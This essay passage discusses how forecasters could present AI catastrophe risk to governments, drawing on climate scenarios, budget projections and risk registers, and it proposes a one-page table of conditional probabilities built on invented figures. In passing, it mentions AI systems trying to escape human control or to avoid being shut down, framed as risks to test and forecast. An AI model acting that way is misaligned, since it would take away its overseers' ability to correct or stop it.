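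Opponents of probabilities also argued that a published probability would change the behaviour it described. *Global-Change Scenarios* gives two replies. The first is that the effect on global emissions would be large only if the scenarios strongly influenced their readers and those readers strongly influenced emissions. The second is that a scenario without a probability can influence people too, so leaving the number out doesn't solve the problem. The second reply applies equally well to AI, but the first doesn't, because a few companies and two governments control much of AI development and all of them read the forecasts. *Global-Change Scenarios* also describes the problem as more serious, and explicit probabilities as less valuable, when forecasters work closely with national policymakers.

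Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, agreed that reactions to information are largely impossible to predict, but saw promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. In the terminology of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), scenarios have no likelihoods, but a "conditional probabilistic" future can have one that depends on stated assumptions. A scientist can then give the probability of three degrees of warming under a particular emissions path without estimating how likely the world is to follow that path.

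Lempert and colleagues proposed starting from the policies. A computer generates thousands of possible futures, and analysts look for the ones in which a proposed policy fails. They then look for inexpensive ways to guard against those failures. Analysts still need probabilities, but they need fewer of them, and later in the process. One study's main result was how likely severe climate damage and high climate variability would have to be before a government should switch strategies. The thresholds of 0.17 percent for the testing law and 7 percent for the moratorium are simple examples of such a result. To use them, officials only need to know whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

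Smith and Stern (2011) argued that people can act rationally on climate change even when they can't derive probabilities from climate science, because scientists can be sure that some impacts would be huge without being able to quantify them. This argument only partly applies to AI, because physics connects emissions to warming, whereas experts still dispute whether advanced AI would try to escape human control at all.

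The US review concluded that the case for giving probabilities is strongest when the output is one number or a few, and weakest for detailed scenarios of how the world might change. The case is also stronger when a forecast has many different readers, because most of them can't question the people who made it. By this test, forecasters should attach a probability to "AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2036" but not to every event in *AI 2027*.

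### When readers turn a scenario into a forecast

The next generation of climate scenarios had the same problem. Around 2011, scientists adopted four standard pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, described a world without climate policy in which coal use grows about fivefold by 2100. It came from the high end of published projections, but because the other three pathways all assumed some effort to limit emissions, many researchers and journalists reported its effects as the result of "business as usual." Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, since the world already had climate policies and cheaper clean energy. They worried that it made the problem look harder to solve than it was.

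A worst-case scenario written for the US Defense Department was also misread. In 2002 its Office of Net Assessment asked a consulting firm to imagine how abrupt climate change might affect national security. The consultants described a sudden cooling around the North Atlantic, with 400 million people migrating between 2010 and 2020, and acknowledged that they were pushing the limits of plausibility. In 2004 a London newspaper said it had obtained the study secretly, and used it to criticise American climate policy. Other coverage suggested that the government had suppressed the study. The office had to explain that it was a consultant's speculation.

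Readers of *AI 2027* made the same mistake. In the comments on a later post by the AI Futures Project, one reader complained that Daniel Kokotajlo had told everyone there was a year or maybe two left. Kokotajlo replied that the group had always spread its probabilities over several years, and that his own median for human-level AI had been 2028 and a colleague's had been 2030 or 2032. Someone also pointed out that many people took 2027 to be a high-confidence forecast. The title encouraged this reading, as did the text's description of the scenario's pace as roughly the writers' median guess.

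Readers who see three scenarios tend to pick the middle one and treat it as the forecast, so many scenario developers provide an even number. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting system that would label the future forecasters consider most likely differently from one a user has asked the system to imagine. Labels help, but readers will still have to guess how likely the imagined future is.

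### Figures for stated policies

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives governments separate projections for separate policies. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carry out their pledges, so keeping the pledges would reduce projected warming by 0.3 to 0.5°C. Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report Despite Progress World Still Far Behind Climate Targets* reports that UNEP considers the world virtually certain to pass 1.5°C by 2100 under current policies, but gives it a 21 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C if governments meet both their pledges and their net-zero targets.

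Neither of UNEP's temperature figures is a forecast of what will happen, because neither accounts for how likely governments are to keep their promises. Yet in a summary line of its own press release, UNEP wrote that temperatures were "now predicted to reach 2.3-2.5°C", without adding that this figure assumes the promises are kept. Further down, UNEP did note that 0.1°C of the improvement since the previous year came from changes in method. AI forecasters should also report how much of any change in their forecasts comes from changes in method, so that readers don't mistake it for a change in the danger.

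Budget forecasters have worked with the same distinction for decades. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) bases its main projection on current law, even when few people expect the law to stay the same. In June 2012, large tax cuts were due to expire at the end of the year. CBO projected that federal debt would fall to about 53 percent of annual national output by 2037 if they expired and other scheduled savings took effect. In its alternative projection, Congress extended the tax cuts and cancelled much of the savings, and debt rose to about 200 percent. The following January, Congress made most of the tax cuts permanent.

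The current-law figure still gave Congress a fixed starting point for measuring the cost of each new bill, and it didn't require CBO's economists to predict how politicians would vote. But anyone who took it for a forecast would have thought the debt was under control.

Forecasts that assume planned policy can also mislead. From 2011, British chancellors repeatedly scheduled rises in fuel duty, which the official forecasts had to include, and then cancelled them. Governments may likewise drop AI laws they have announced but not passed. A forecast of the risk under planned policy therefore needs a separate estimate of how likely the plan is to be carried out.

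### Who is reading

Which forecast officials need depends on how much they can influence the outcome. *Global-Change Scenarios* explains that an engineer designing a sea wall has almost no influence on the climate and should plan for the emissions that are likely after accounting for everyone's efforts to cut them. Officials who decide on those efforts need to see what would happen if they did nothing. If they see only futures in which strict policies have already cut emissions, they may conclude that strict policies are unnecessary.

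A city preparing its water supply for AI-assisted cyberattacks can use an all-things-considered forecast, but a government deciding whether to license AI developers can't. How a government should treat other countries' policies depends on the decision it is making. When it writes its own laws, it should treat what China or the United States will do as uncertain. When it negotiates a treaty with them, their policies are among the things it is trying to choose.

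Governments mostly receive descriptions of AI risk without probabilities. The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, reviews the evidence on loss of control and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. The report says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically, but it doesn't say which is most likely. A document that needs the approval of so many experts could hardly give one number, but it could have reported the range of its contributors' estimates.

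The British government publishes probabilities for many other dangers. Its 2023 National Risk Register places the reasonable worst case for each emergency in one of five probability bands, from less than 0.2 percent to more than 25 percent. AI appears only among the long-term "chronic" risks, which get no score. A minister can therefore compare the chance of a pandemic with the chance of a major power cut, but not with the chance of an AI catastrophe.

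### A one-page report

A better report could fit on one page. The example here is written for a national government and uses invented numbers. It first defines the event and the period: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, AI, or people using it, kills at least a tenth of humanity or permanently removes human governments from power." It then gives the risk under each of three policies.

| Policy | Chance that it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if governments adopted it whatever the danger | Middle half of forecasters (for the previous column) |
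|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current: only the laws in force on 1 January 2027 | 30% | 8% | 11% | 2% to 22% |
| Planned: those laws plus the testing requirements that governments have announced | 50% | 8% | 8% | 1% to 15% |
| Strong: a treaty, with inspections, that limits the most capable systems | 20% | 5% | 3% | 0.5% to 7% |

The all-things-considered risk is about 7 percent, the average of the "risk if it happens" column weighted by the chance of each policy. A government comparing policies should use the next column instead. Governments tend to respond more strongly when the danger is greater, so the "risk if it happens" column makes strong policies look less effective than they are. In the next column, the planned laws reduce the risk by 3 percentage points and the treaty reduces it by 8.

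A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that AI has no natural "no mitigation" case, because companies have to make their systems controllable to sell them. Forecasters can avoid that problem by using the laws in force on a given date as the baseline, as in the first row.

The report should next state what the forecasters agree on. Even the middle half of their estimates of the risk under current policy span a factor of 11. But suppose 26 of the 30 forecasters think the treaty would at least halve that risk. A government can rely on that agreement more than on any single figure in the table, though it would still need an estimate of the risk to decide whether halving it justifies the treaty. Two or three sentences should explain why the most and least worried forecasters disagree, and the page should name each participant and their employer.

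It should also list what would change the estimate. For example, independent testers will spend 2027 measuring how often AI systems try to avoid being shut down. The forecasters give a 40 percent chance that such attempts will be frequent. They would then raise their estimate from 11 percent to 17 percent, and otherwise lower it to 7 percent. The two possible results must average 11 percent (0.4 × 17 + 0.6 × 7), because a forecaster who expected the test to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already. Officials can agree in advance what they will do in each case, which is the purpose of RAND's triggers.

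Finally, the report should say whether its estimates include the effect of publishing it. Suppose the forecasters think publication makes the treaty 2 percentage points more likely and current policy 2 points less likely, and have included this in the 20 percent. This changes the overall risk by 2 percent of the difference between 11 and 3, or about 0.16 percentage points. That is far smaller than the disagreement among the forecasters, so one sentence of disclosure is enough. If a government has promised to act once the official estimate passes a certain level, the effect could be much larger, and the forecasters would need to look for a fixed point or leave out the overall figure.

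Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still object to the table because its ranges are wide and its numbers rest on judgement. But they also ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence clearly, and this format makes that easier. Someone who shares their objection could delete the percentages and keep the event, the policies and the planned test. The government would then know what to watch for, but it would have no estimate of how much more the treaty would achieve than the laws it already plans to pass.

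### How officials read probabilities

Critics of numerical forecasts worry that officials will trust them too much. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who read only verbal descriptions of the chances. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. This is a reason to give officials numbers from practised forecasters rather than ask them to produce their own. The experiments don't show which AI policy officials would choose, because either restricting AI or leaving it alone can look like the risky action.

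People can misunderstand probabilities expressed in words. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10 percent, but when David Budescu and colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries, people tended to read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50 percent than it intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase reduced the misunderstanding.

Even when people agree on a number, they may disagree about whether it is large. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. It could help to print a more familiar risk beside the forecast, such as the chance of a severe pandemic over the same ten years.

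Conditional probabilities are even harder to understand. In a 1998 study, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors how likely it was that a patient with a positive test result had the disease. The doctors answered correctly in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities, and in 46 percent when given counts, such as how many of 1,000 patients had the disease and how many of those tested positive. There is little reason to expect legislators to do better, since doctors use such tests at work.

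The table can also be written as counts. Out of 1,000 possible futures, governments keep current policy in 300, carry out their plans in 500 and sign the treaty in 200. Catastrophe happens in 24 of the first group, 40 of the second and 10 of the third, or 74 in all. This version shows where the 7 percent comes from without a formula, and makes it harder to mistake the risk under one policy for the overall risk.

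None of these experiments gave officials conditional forecasts of a catastrophe. Researchers could run such an experiment cheaply by giving some legislative staff the full page and others only the 7 percent, then asking both groups a week later what the treaty would achieve. If those who saw the full page also remember only the 7 percent, forecasters should move that figure to the end of the page or publish it separately for readers who aren't choosing a policy.
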